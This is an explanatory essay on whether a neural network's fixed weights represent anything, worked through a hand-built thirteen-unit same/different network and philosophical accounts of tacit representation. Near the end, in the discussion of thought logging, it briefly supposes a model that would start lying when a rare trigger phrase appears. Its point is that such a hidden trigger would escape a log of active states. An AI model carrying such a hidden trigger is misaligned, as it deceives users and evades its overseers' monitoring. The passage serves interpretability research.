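# When a neural network's fixed weights count as representing something, and how content is assigned to its internal states

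## Weights, activations and what it takes to represent something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It does this by running numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure, rather than a programmer writing rules, adjusts the numbers inside the network until the outputs are good enough, so researchers have to look inside the finished network to learn how it works. They usually describe what they find in terms of representation, saying that one unit represents a curve or that some pattern of values represents a dog's head. Philosophers of mind have long talked about brains in the same way, and they still disagree about what makes such a statement true.

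A trained network's weights are numbers that stay the same from run to run, while its activations are numbers that change with the input. We can fairly naturally treat an activation as a signal about the input, but it is harder to say whether the weights also represent anything, and how we could tell.

### Fixed numbers and changing ones

The fixed numbers are the network's weights. In the plainest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, each unit takes the values of the units in the layer before it, multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. In symbols,

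a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

where a⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of values in layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ is the grid of weights leading into that layer, b⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of biases and σ is the non-linear function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. The values a⁽ˡ⁾ are the activations. Training settles W and b (the biases count among the weights from here on), and after that only the activations vary.

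Large language models have the same division. They are usually transformers, which Budding (2025) describes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* as a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which lets the model draw on earlier words, and a multilayer perceptron. In Budding's example, the model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes activations throughout the stack but leaves every weight the same.

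A circuit is a part of a network, including its weights, that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. Finding circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what networks do by uncovering the causal mechanisms inside them.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most networks are far too big to follow number by number, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes one that is small enough. It has thirteen units, with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. "Hidden" only means between input and output. Here each input is 0 or 1. The inputs form two pairs, and the network has to compute whether the pairs match, meaning that the values are the same in both pairs or different in both. The pairs in (1,0,1,0) match because the values differ in both, while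 those in (1,0,1,1) don't because the values differ only in the first. Psychologists use tasks like this to test for abstract thought, because the subject must compare two relations and not just two objects. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons so far have not.

The obvious method has three steps: check whether the first pair is the same, check whether the second pair is the same, then check whether those two answers agree. The network's first hidden layer does the groundwork for the first two checks:

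h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1 and the other is 0. Either way h₁ + h₂ comes to |x₁ − x₂|, the size of the difference; call it p. Likewise h₃ + h₄ comes to |x₃ − x₄|, or q. The second hidden layer holds the four values ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output adds the first two of these and takes away 0.99 times each of the others:

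y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)

A result of zero or less means that the relations match. Four inputs cover every combination of same and different:

| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | p | q | y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1,0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | match |
| (1,0,1,1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no match |
| (1,1,0,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no match |
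| (1,1,0,0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | match |

The other twelve inputs produce these same outputs. The value is 0.99 rather than 1 because with 1, mismatches would produce exactly 0 and the network would classify them as matches.

The last weight matrix in the original has +0.99 where the formula above has −0.99. The plus sign must be a slip, because with it (1,0,1,0) would give +1.98 and the network would reject a true match. Two larger versions of the same example have the minus sign. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) writes the factor as −(1 − ε), where ε is a small number, and the code in Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* sets it to −0.999999. The thirteen-unit version also puts y through a final ReLU, which turns −1.98 into 0 but doesn't change any verdict.

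People chose the example network's weights by hand, so nobody disputes how it works, and any disagreement about what it represents must be about representation. Such agreement about the mechanism is rare. The *Causal Abstraction* paper remarks that when researchers train a network on this task, the weights alone give no indication of whether it uses the three-step method.

### Vehicles and contents

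Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating a representation's vehicle with its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams, 2024) separates the two, as is standard in philosophy. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents, the condition in the world that determines whether it is right or wrong. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content.

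Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for the part of a network that represents something and for the thing it represents. Williams collects examples from two of the field's best-known papers. In one, features are things that weights connect, which puts them inside the network, but elsewhere in the same paper a feature is something the network detects in a picture, which puts it outside. The slip matters because what a network represents, such as dogs or just fluffy things, is a separate question from which part of the network represents it. A researcher can have a good answer to either question without the other.

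In the small network, Geiger, Harding and Icard take the hidden units in pairs. When h₁ and h₂ are equal, that state of the network stands for "the first two inputs are the same". The vehicle has to be the pair because h₁ can be 0 whether or not the inputs are the same. It is 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), but also for (0,1). They add that this content depends on the inputs and the output already having contents of their own. For example, if x₃ and x₄ stand for the expressions on two faces, then h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the expressions are the same.

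### Carrying information and being wrong

One possible explanation of why h₁ and h₂ have this content is that they vary with what they represent, since they are equal exactly when the first pair is the same. A state that varies reliably with some condition carries information about it, and machine learning researchers often require nothing more to call a state a representation. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), for example, uses "internal representation" for the whole list of a network's hidden activations on a given input, whatever those activations do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes this usage and suggests that people chose the word because they assumed the activations serve to encode something for the network to use.

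*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) calls this loosest usage Level 1. Any non-constant function of some data then represents that data, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Stricter usages require that the information be useful and in a form the system could use, or that the system actually use it. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because they think different levels suit different kinds of research. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) also accept the engineering sense, which they find useful and well motivated. They object to gathering evidence of representation in the loose sense and then drawing conclusions that require the strict one.

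The loose sense of representation leaves no room for error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both expand as they warm up, so both carry information about the temperature. Only the thermometer has the function of representing it, so only the thermometer can be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a case closer to minds, in which someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual system clearly seems to be misrepresenting where things are, yet its states vary with the positions of objects just as reliably as anyone else's. A theory that mentions only information therefore gives no grounds for calling those states wrong.

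The small network can also be made to give a wrong verdict. If we give it (1,0,1,1), for which the right verdict is "no match", and overwrite h₃ with a 1 before the second layer is computed, then p and q are both 1, y is −1.98, and the verdict is "match". It is natural to say that h₃ and h₄ have misrepresented the second pair as different and that the rest of the network has used this mistaken information. That description assumes that the two units have the function of registering sameness. Some interpretability researchers include the possibility of misrepresentation in their definition of the term. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "representation" for activation patterns that carry information, that the network uses, and that can misrepresent.

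The same two units also carry information that the rest of the network does not use. The values of h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0 for the input (1,0), and 0 and 1 for the input (0,1), so the pair carries information about which input is larger. The second layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 1 for both inputs, so this information is lost. The units still represent the order of the inputs at Level 1, but not on a stricter view that requires something downstream to depend on that order.

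The weights are the same for all sixteen inputs, so they carry no information about which one the network has received, and even in the loosest sense they have no content about the current input. Trained weights do depend on the training data, and at Level 1 that would make them representations of it. But in that sense a green leaf represents past sunshine, an example Baker and colleagues use to show how permissive the standard is. People who credit weights with content usually mean instead that the weights embody a rule.

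### Conforming to a rule, holding it tacitly, representing it explicitly

The obvious candidate for the first hidden layer's rule is that two things are the same when their difference is zero. The units h₁ and h₂ register the result of applying this rule to one pair of inputs. Does anything in the network represent the rule itself?

Budding describes three relations that a system can have to a rule, following distinctions the philosopher Martin Davies drew in 1990. The weakest is conformity. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever produces that behaviour. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It may conform to the rule that pointed ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and also to the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would show which rule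 its behaviour matches in that case, but this would only describe the behaviour more exactly, not explain it.

The small network's verdicts fit both the rule "the two pairs match in being same or different" and the rule "the number of 1s in the input is even". These rules agree on all sixteen possible inputs of 0s and 1s, so no further test with such inputs could separate them. Yet no unit in the network keeps a count. A printed list of the sixteen inputs and their correct verdicts would also fit both rules, without comparing pairs or counting 1s.

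Explicit representation is the strongest relation, in which a distinct state carries the content and later processing reads it. Budding's example is an older style of AI program with a database of statements. When asked for the capital of France, the program retrieves the entry "Paris is the capital of France" and bases its answer on it. The small network has explicit states for its results, since the second layer reads h₁ and h₂, but it has no explicit state for the rule. A computer running the network does fetch the weights from memory, much as it would fetch a database entry, but each weight is only a +1 or a −1, and neither number is a statement about sameness.

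Tacit representation, which many authors call "implicit", lies in between. The content belongs to the way the system processes its inputs, and no separate state carries it. On Davies's account, as Budding presents it, a system needs more than behaviour that conforms to a rule to know the rule tacitly. The rule must also describe a structure inside the system that causes the behaviour. The printed list of verdicts would fail this requirement. The network at least looks like a candidate, because its weights carry out a subtraction and its verdict depends on whether the result is zero. If the weight from x₂ to h₁ is changed from −1 to −0.5, the input (1,1,0,0) gives h₁ = 0.5 and y = 0.005, so the network now reports a mismatch even though each pair consists of two identical values.

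None of this shows that the weights have content. A sceptic can accept every number above and still say that the weights just do the comparing, and that "the rule" is an observer's summary of what they do. The sceptic can add that if this were enough for representation, any fixed process that fits a regularity would represent it, and calling something a representation would be uninformative. The network also does its subtraction with one set of weights for x₁ and x₂ and a separate set for x₃ and x₄, so anyone who says that it tacitly holds a rule about sameness has to decide whether it holds one rule or two.

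## Why crediting a fixed circuit with content can be empty

The sceptic's worry about the small network concerns the regularity that two numbers are equal exactly when their difference is zero. The worry is easier to assess as a list of premises.

1. The first hidden layer reliably registers equal pairs because its weights fit this regularity.
2. Anything that behaves reliably because its structure fits a regularity represents that regularity.
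3. So the weights represent the regularity.
4. Planets, bacteria, thermostats and lookup tables also behave reliably because their structure fits some regularity.
5. So they represent regularities too.
6. If all of these represent, then saying that a circuit represents a regularity tells us only that it fits one.

A planet follows Kepler's laws, which describe the shape of its orbit and how its speed varies, without using any stored information. Some bacteria swim towards sugar because their ancestors left more descendants when they found it, so by premise 2 these bacteria represent a fact about their own fitness. A thermostat works because metal expands as it warms. The printed list of sixteen inputs and verdicts is a lookup table that works because its entries fit the rule for matching pairs.

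The sceptic concludes that if premise 2 is false, the network's success gives no reason to credit its weights with content, and if premise 2 is true, crediting them with content is empty. Most defenders of tacit representation give up premise 2 and look for a stricter one, such as Davies's demand for a suitable causal structure inside the system. Others keep something close to premise 2 and reject premise 6, because they think some of the systems that qualify are more interesting than others. Premise 4 is doubtful for planets, since a planet has no task to succeed or fail at, but this objection doesn't apply to the other three cases.

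This trivialisation problem combines three complaints: too many systems count as representing something, too many rules for assigning content fit any one system, and attributing content adds nothing to the causal explanation. An answer to one may not help with the others.

### Too many systems

The title of de Sousa's *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* (1991) refers to David Marr's theory of vision, in which the visual system finds edges by computing a second derivative of brightness and locating where it changes sign. A falling stone also moves exactly as calculus predicts, and nobody thinks it knows calculus. But a cook who follows a memorised recipe does know the rule. Riding a bicycle is a harder case. To stay upright, a rider has to turn the handlebars so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. Riders do this, but the rule is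 no use to them in that form.

De Sousa's solution is to ask why the process exists. He says a process has a function if it exists because processes of that kind have generally had a certain effect. Edge-detecting cells exist because of what such cells do for animals, but a stone's fall has no such explanation. He also requires the function to come from evolution, since a thermostat's purpose belongs to its designers and users. This rules out the thermostat, the printed list and the hand-built network, but not the bacterium. Trained networks are harder to classify. They didn't evolve biologically, but training keeps weights because of their effects. De Sousa says in a note that if a machine discovered its own categories, guided only by very general values, those categories would belong to it rather than being imposed from outside. Most networks learn from examples that people have chosen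 or labelled, so it is unclear how many would meet that condition.

*Representation Re-construed* proposes a similar restriction, under which scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This would exclude thermostats and, presumably, most neural networks.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect too many systems to qualify. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof covered only some regulators, but Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a related result for all of them. They consider an agent in state x and an environment in state y. An observer decides which pairs (x, y) are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of acceptable pairs that the two together never leave once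 they are in it. The observer can then interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Suppose the agent acts, receives a sensory input and moves to state x′. Virgo and colleagues prove that ψ(x′) includes every environment state that someone who started with the beliefs ψ(x) would still think possible after the same action and input. The attributed beliefs therefore change like those of a reasoner who may forget things.

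A doorstop is a good regulator by this definition. It has only one state, so the observer has to assign it a single, unchanging belief, roughly that things are as they should be and will stay that way. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence, in effect rejecting premise 6, because they regard a model as part of an observer's interpretation and not as a property of the system alone. They call the doorstop's model trivial because its beliefs don't depend on its state, unlike a detective's, which would change with each new clue.

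The distinction works better for activations than for weights. Weights never change during a run, so by this test they look like the doorstop. This doesn't prove that they hold no rule, since a rule is also supposed to stay the same, but we would need another way to tell them apart from a doorstop.

### Too many rules

Even if only a few systems represented anything, we would still have to say which rule each one represented. Quine, in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English. One uses an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other uses a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but only the one he learned guides it.

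For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Noam Chomsky held that rules of grammar also guide native speakers who couldn't state them. Quine replied that if two grammars allow the same sentences, linguists need further evidence to say that one guides a speaker and the other doesn't. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King argues that Chomsky never adequately answered this, and recommends Michael Devitt's approach, which separates the rules that describe a language from the rules by which speakers process it. In the small network, the rule about matching pairs would describe the correct verdicts, and the subtractions and sums would be the processing.

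The network has its own version of the Danish schools. On inputs of 0s and 1s its verdicts are always right, but its arithmetic works for any real numbers, and there it sometimes goes wrong. Suppose that both pairs differ, so that p and q are both above zero and the right verdict is "match". If p is the larger, then

y = (p − q) − 0.99(p + q) = 0.01p − 1.99q

which is above zero whenever p is more than 199 times q. The same holds with p and q exchanged. For the input (200,0,1,0), p is 200, q is 1 and y is 0.01, so the network reports "no match" although both pairs differ.

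A third rule, the ratio rule, also fits every input of 0s and 1s. Under it, the pairs match unless one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's. The other two rules that fit are the intended one about sameness and the one about an even number of 1s.

| Input | y | Network | Sameness rule | Counting rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1,0) | −1.98 | match | match | match | match |
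| (2,0,1,0) | −1.97 | match | match | no match | match |
| (200,0,1,0) | 0.01 | no match | match | no match | no match |

The ratio rule fits the network on all real inputs, including those where one difference is zero. If the weights represent whichever rule fits best, they represent the ratio rule, and the network never makes a mistake. If they represent the sameness rule, (200,0,1,0) is a mistake. Changing the constant from 0.99 would move the limit without removing the problem. For a constant c, the limit is (1 + c)/(1 − c), so the 0.999999 in Geiger's tutorial code raises it to 1,999,999.

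Looking inside the network gives us evidence that Quine's linguists lacked. No unit counts 1s, which is a good reason to reject the counting rule even before we test it on new inputs. But the sameness rule and the ratio rule describe the same sums, one with exceptions and the other without, so we can't decide between them by learning more about the mechanism.

Geiger and colleagues discuss the general problem. When a network almost carries out some algorithm, there is usually a rival algorithm that reproduces its errors, and strictly speaking the network implements the rival. To call anything an error, we have to prefer the less accurate description. One possible reason to prefer it is that the larger system treats the wrong response as an error and tends to correct it. Another is that the simpler algorithm may be a better guide to new cases. The first reason doesn't apply to the small network,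 because nothing corrects it. As for the second, the sameness rule is perhaps simpler, but the ratio rule is hardly complicated, and it is the better guide to inputs like (200,0,1,0).

One objection to the ratio rule is that the number 199 appears nowhere in the network. De Sousa borrows a similar case from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a computer's operating system begins to "thrash", or grind to a halt, at around 35 users. The programmer can't find the 35 in memory and raise it to 60, because it is only a consequence of how the whole machine is set up. It would be odd to say that the machine represents 35, and 199 is likewise only a consequence of 0.99. But nothing in the weights stands for sameness either, so anyone who rejects the ratio rule for this reason needs to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to the sameness rule.

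The problem is less severe for the first hidden layer alone. With (200,0,1,0), h₁ and h₂ are 200 and 0, while h₃ and h₄ are 1 and 0. Both pairs correctly register a difference, and the mistake arises only when the later weights combine the results. Someone who credits only the first layer with a rule about sameness can therefore ignore the 199. But the first layer's weights also fit a rule about which number is larger, and the only reason to prefer sameness is that the second layer's output is the same in either order.

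### A job for the content to do

The third complaint would remain even if we settled on a system and a rule. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, traces his doubts to the mid-1980s, when he was a graduate student in San Diego and researchers there were developing connectionism, the modelling of the mind with neural networks. He kept asking how the nodes or connections functioned as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?"

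In his book, Ramsey turns the question into what he calls the job-description challenge. Anyone who calls a physical state a representation has to explain how it serves as one in the system, and do so without making the notion uninteresting or cutting it off from what we ordinarily mean by the word. A theory of content doesn't meet the challenge by itself, because it only specifies what a state means once we have granted that the state is a representation. Ramsey thinks classical computer models of the mind do meet the challenge. They often explain a capacity by positing an inner model of something, whose symbols have to stand in for parts of that thing. A program that plans a journey by searching a stored map would be an example.

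Ramsey thinks tacit representation fails. In the chapter *Tacit representation and its problems*, he describes the notion as resting on a close link between a system's dispositions and the knowledge it supposedly holds inexplicitly. If so, we could just talk about the dispositions. In a review of Ramsey's book, Sprevak explains that Ramsey would redescribe most so-called representations as causal relays or dispositions and expects cognitive science to carry on much as before.

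The small network shows why this question is hard to answer. We can already use its arithmetic to predict its verdict for every input and the effect of changing any weight. If we add that the weights tacitly represent a rule about sameness, we can't predict anything new.

Geiger and colleagues largely concede this for a single network whose behaviour we have specified completely. But researchers almost always see only a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by the three-step method, she should also manage pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she can tell up from down but still fails with the arrows, the state we had in mind didn't represent sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments by Huang and colleagues, who found that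 locating an algorithm's variables inside a language model helped them predict its behaviour on unfamiliar variants of a task.

This is a good argument for finding out which algorithm a system uses, but a weaker one for crediting its weights with content. Kepler's laws predict the orbits of undiscovered planets, and the planets don't have to represent the laws. Content does contribute to the prediction about the child. Faces and arrows may look nothing alike, and we expect success to carry over only because we think the same inner state registers sameness for both. But that state corresponds to an activation, and the prediction doesn't require the system to also represent the rule that produces it.

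Ward (2026) answers the challenge for directive states, which guide a system towards an outcome. In Ward's view, such a state is a representation only if it isn't tied to particular behaviours, so that it can help bring about the same outcome in different ways. The small network's weights wouldn't meet this condition, since they only ever contribute to one fixed calculation.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond thinks that the challenge starts from the wrong question. He asks what scientists gain by calling something a representation, rather than what makes it one. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. For example, researchers describe a pin-and-slot part in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation, as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This lets them use what they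 know about the moon to work out what the part does. The part's shape stays fixed while the device runs, so the case is similar to that of a circuit's weights.

On Richmond's approach, representational description is most useful when a system is complex and we want to explain how it copes with something outside itself. We could describe a Watt governor, a mechanical speed regulator for engines, this way, but its dynamics are easy enough to follow without it. The thirteen-unit network's dynamics are also easy to follow, but those of a language model with billions of weights are not. Richmond also treats misrepresentation practically, as a label for cases that we can usually leave out of a model to keep it simple. We can set (200,0,1,0) aside as an error when explaining how the small network handles ordinary inputs, but we should use the ratio rule if we want to know when the network fails.

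This is probably the best reply to Ramsey, but it doesn't rescue premise 2. Richmond says his account would be hopeless as a definition, because it would imply that a mouse's hippocampus represents any computer program that navigates in a similar way. He thinks the causal structure scientists describe is real, and that they can understand it without deciding whether anything in it has the special property of being a representation. His account therefore doesn't settle whether weights have that property.

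### Why the attribution still tempts

Tacit representation is appealing partly because of a regress argument, which shows that a system can't contain a written statement of every rule it follows. Lewis Carroll published the classic version in 1895, as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts p, and accepts that if p then q, but won't conclude q. Achilles protests that anyone who accepts those two premises must accept q. The tortoise agrees to add this as a third premise, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth premise, that the first three imply q, and the regress never ends. The tortoise has to make an inference, and adding another statement can't replace that step.

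Stored knowledge in a machine raises the same difficulty. A program with a database of statements needs something to retrieve and use them. If we store instructions for this, something has to apply the instructions. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, attributes the point to Gilbert Ryle and says that the obvious solution is to build this know-how into the system's wiring. Daniel Dennett counts such built-in know-how as tacitly represented information. Simms also reports an example from Ruth Millikan, in which a visual system's wiring leads from corners and edges to representations of objects. Someone might say that this wiring assumes that corners mean objects.

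The regress proves that some processing must work without consulting a stored rule. To conclude that this processing has content, we would also have to assume that a system can act in accordance with a rule only by representing it in some way. Carroll's story doesn't support that assumption and is just as compatible with the view that the basic steps need no content. Zenon Pylyshyn, whom de Sousa cites, describes a computer's basic operations as happening because of the laws of nature and not because anyone programmed them. De Sousa also quotes Robert Cummins, who uses the term "E-representation" for the sense in which a system represents any process that it carries out. Cummins says that attributing E-representation to a system S is "just another way of saying that S has the structure in question".

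The regress is a problem even for people who think that processing has content. If tacit content can affect behaviour only when something reads or applies it, the regress starts again. Otherwise, the processing would go on in the same way without the content, and Ramsey's complaint applies again.

A process can have a standard of success without having content, so a defender can't show that the basic steps have content just by replying that they can be right or wrong. A tortoise that accepted q and "if p then q" might infer p, which would be a mistake in reasoning even though the laws of nature would govern that step as well as any other. De Sousa's appeal to function might explain why it is a mistake, if the process exists because it generally leads to true conclusions. But a heart also has a function, and it fails at that function when it pumps too little blood, yet it doesn't represent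 anything by pumping.

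## Choosing what bears the content: activations, weights or the whole process

The claim that a circuit knows what sameness is could be about its activations on one run, the weights that persist between runs, or the whole process that turns its inputs into outputs. These three behave differently in the small network.

Overwriting h₃ in the middle of a run may cause one wrong verdict, but it doesn't affect the next run. If we again change the x₂-to-h₁ weight from −1 to −0.5, the change persists across runs. A first pair of (1,1) now gives p = 0.5. The network then reports a mismatch when the second pair is equal (y = 0.005) and a match when it is unequal (y = 0.5 − 0.99 × 1.5 = −0.985), so it is wrong every time on all four inputs that begin with (1,1). We can also leave every weight alone and change the process. Suppose the first hidden layer stops applying ReLU and lets negative numbers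 through. Then h₁ is x₁ − x₂ and h₂ is x₂ − x₁, which always add up to zero. The same happens with h₃ and h₄, so p and q are 0 for every input and the network always reports a match. Since weights that compare two values in one process do nothing useful in another, anyone who says they have content has to mean the weights as used in a particular architecture.

| Question | Activations | Weights | Whole process |
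|---|---|---|---|
| Does it vary with the input? | Yes | No | Each run differs, but the procedure stays the same |
| What would it be for it to be wrong? | It registers this pair as different when the values are equal | It makes the network mishandle a whole class of pairs | Its verdicts break the rule that it is supposed to follow |
| What reads it? | Later layers | Nothing looks it up as a statement, but it scales the activations that pass through it | Nothing inside the network, though people may rely on its results |
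| How can we change it on its own? | Overwrite a value during a run | Edit a number between runs | Change the arithmetic or the order of the steps |

The claim that weights read activations is the least secure. A unit multiplies an activation by a weight, and multiplication gives the same result in either order, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which number is the message and which is its reader. We call the activation the message because it depends on the input.

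### Dennett's three styles

People who think a system can represent something without a separate state for it usually start from Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). Dennett calls information explicit if a physical object in the right part of the system has an interpretation and the system has some mechanism for reading it. He uses "implicit" only for what follows logically from the explicit information, a narrower meaning than the word usually has. In an example from Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it never draws the conclusion.

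Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some intermediate results, but it doesn't store the statement that 2 + 2 = 4. Engineers wired it so that its answers would agree with arithmetic. Spitzer compares it with a calculator that looks up each sum in a table. The table's entries would be explicit representations, because the calculator would consult them. The two machines could give identical answers, so we would have to open them up to find out which kind of representation each one used.

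Chandler (2000) points out in *On Being Inexplicit* that Dennett admitted he had given "tacit" only an "impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had pointed to examples without saying what they had in common.

Spitzer tries to do better with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a representation must carry information about something and have the function of carrying it. The calculator's circuitry has the right function, since engineers designed it to do arithmetic. It is less clear that it carries information, because Dretske's technical notion requires a state to vary reliably with what it represents, and the truths of arithmetic don't vary. Spitzer relies instead on an everyday sense in which a swimmer who can do a flip turn has information about how to do one. Almost any skill involves information in that sense, so a sceptic who regards skills as mere dispositions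 has no reason to be persuaded. Spitzer also counts the bodily features that let a female cricket find a singing male, including a breathing tube tuned to his song, as a tacit representation of how to find a mate, which means that a large part of the animal bears the content.

Chandler assigns content by function alone. On this account, an organism tacitly believes that certain conditions hold if one of its traits can perform its function only in those conditions and nothing in the organism checks for them. This content belongs to the organism as a whole, and it is false whenever the conditions fail.

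Chandler uses the same idea to explain why we might credit a network with Ohm's law, the rule relating voltage, current and resistance, when its outputs only approximate the law. The network's job is to give answers that agree with Ohm's law, and how closely its outputs fit the law shows how well it does that job. This would also favour the sameness rule over the ratio rule in the small network, provided that a job given by designers is enough. But Chandler's account is so permissive that he can say a fungus which strangles roundworms tacitly wants to kill them.

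Dretske had a stricter condition, that tacit content must link states that have content of their own. Chandler reports this condition but thinks Dennett would reject it. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food has one inner state that registers a red light and another that registers its hunger. It has no inner state for the belief that pressing the lever brings food, so Dretske assigns that belief to the way the rat's other states lead to the action. A network's weights look like good candidates for carrying this kind of content, because they determine how one set of activations leads to the next.

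### Beliefs that aren't active

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Finding the active concepts isn't enough, he argues, because "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" involve the same concepts. Philosophers distinguish occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which usually aren't, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers says a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights.

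Chalmers proposes to work toward thought logging, a program that would list a system's attitudes over time. A log for a chess-playing system might show that it has the goal of winning and assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8. Chalmers acknowledges that a complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably has infinitely many dispositional beliefs of the form "p or q". He suggests logging only the occurrent attitudes or only the most significant ones, or searching for those that meet some criterion.

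The endless list suggests that the notion of a dispositional attitude is flawed, because it leaves out how much work the system must do to make the attitude active. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France is different from being able to deduce a remote consequence of it after a thousand steps. In Dennett's terms, "p or q" is only implicit. Chandler describes David Kirsh's way of measuring this work, on which information is explicit only if the system can get at it in constant time, meaning in a fixed number of steps however much else it has to deal with.

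Kirsh's limit would help with long deductions, but it wouldn't remove all the odd cases. A language model could probably confirm in a single pass through its layers that "Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese" is true. The question supplies the part about the moon, so the weights have to supply only the part about Paris. If we credit the weights only with what the input doesn't provide, the list of what they represent becomes much more sensible.

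Logging only occurrent attitudes would solve the problem more simply, but it could miss important dispositions. Suppose a model would start giving false answers if a certain rare phrase appeared in its input. Until the phrase appears, the model may have no activation connected with lying, and the log will contain nothing unusual, even though the weights that would produce the lies are there all the time.

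### Weights that resemble what they represent

Saying that dispositional beliefs are in the weights doesn't explain how the weights get their content. O'Brien and Opie explain this in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (2005). They think most accounts of neural networks concentrate too much on activations, which are the products of processing. If content is to guide the processing, they argue, it has to be in the weights, which determine how activations change from layer to layer. They were answering Ramsey (1997), who saw no reason to treat weights as representations, because all of a network's know-how is spread over its weights and no weight encodes a particular command.

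One proposal is that the vehicle of content is the fan-in, the list of all the weights that lead into one hidden unit, rather than a single weight. For example, a network that sorts surfaces by colour takes 61 numbers as input, which give the amount of light that a surface reflects at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. It has three hidden units, so it has three fan-ins of 61 weights each.

O'Brien and Opie first trained 20 such networks to sort surfaces into five colours and compared the hidden-layer weights of every pair of networks. The 190 correlations were scattered around zero, so networks that do the same job needn't have similar weights. They then trained networks on about 25 examples each of red, green and blue. When they plotted the weights of a typical network, one fan-in had much the same shape as the average red spectrum, and the other two resembled the average green and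 blue spectra.

The arithmetic explains why this resemblance would be useful. A hidden unit with weights w and input x computes the dot product

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁

before applying its non-linear function. For lists of a given overall size, the dot product is largest when w and x have the same shape. Each fan-in therefore works as a filter for spectra like itself. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the weights represent the colours by resembling them, and that the network succeeds because of this resemblance.

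O'Brien and Opie's account explains how weights could be wrong about a domain in general. If the network had learned from an unusual set of red surfaces, the fan-in for red would match a misleading average. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because they judged the similarity by looking at plots, and their network had exactly as many hidden units as colours. If it had only three hidden units for the five-colour task, its three fan-ins couldn't have matched the five averages one to one.

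The account also gives an awkward result for the small network. The fan-in of h₁ is (1, −1, 0, 0), and its dot product with an input is largest when the input's first pair is (1,0). For h₂, the dot product is largest when the first pair is (0,1). On this account, the weights represent two kinds of unequal pair, and nothing in the first layer's weights resembles an equal pair. The network detects sameness only because the next layer adds h₁ and h₂. Either the weights don't represent sameness, or the vehicle has to include more of the circuit than the fan-ins.

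### Information in the links between states

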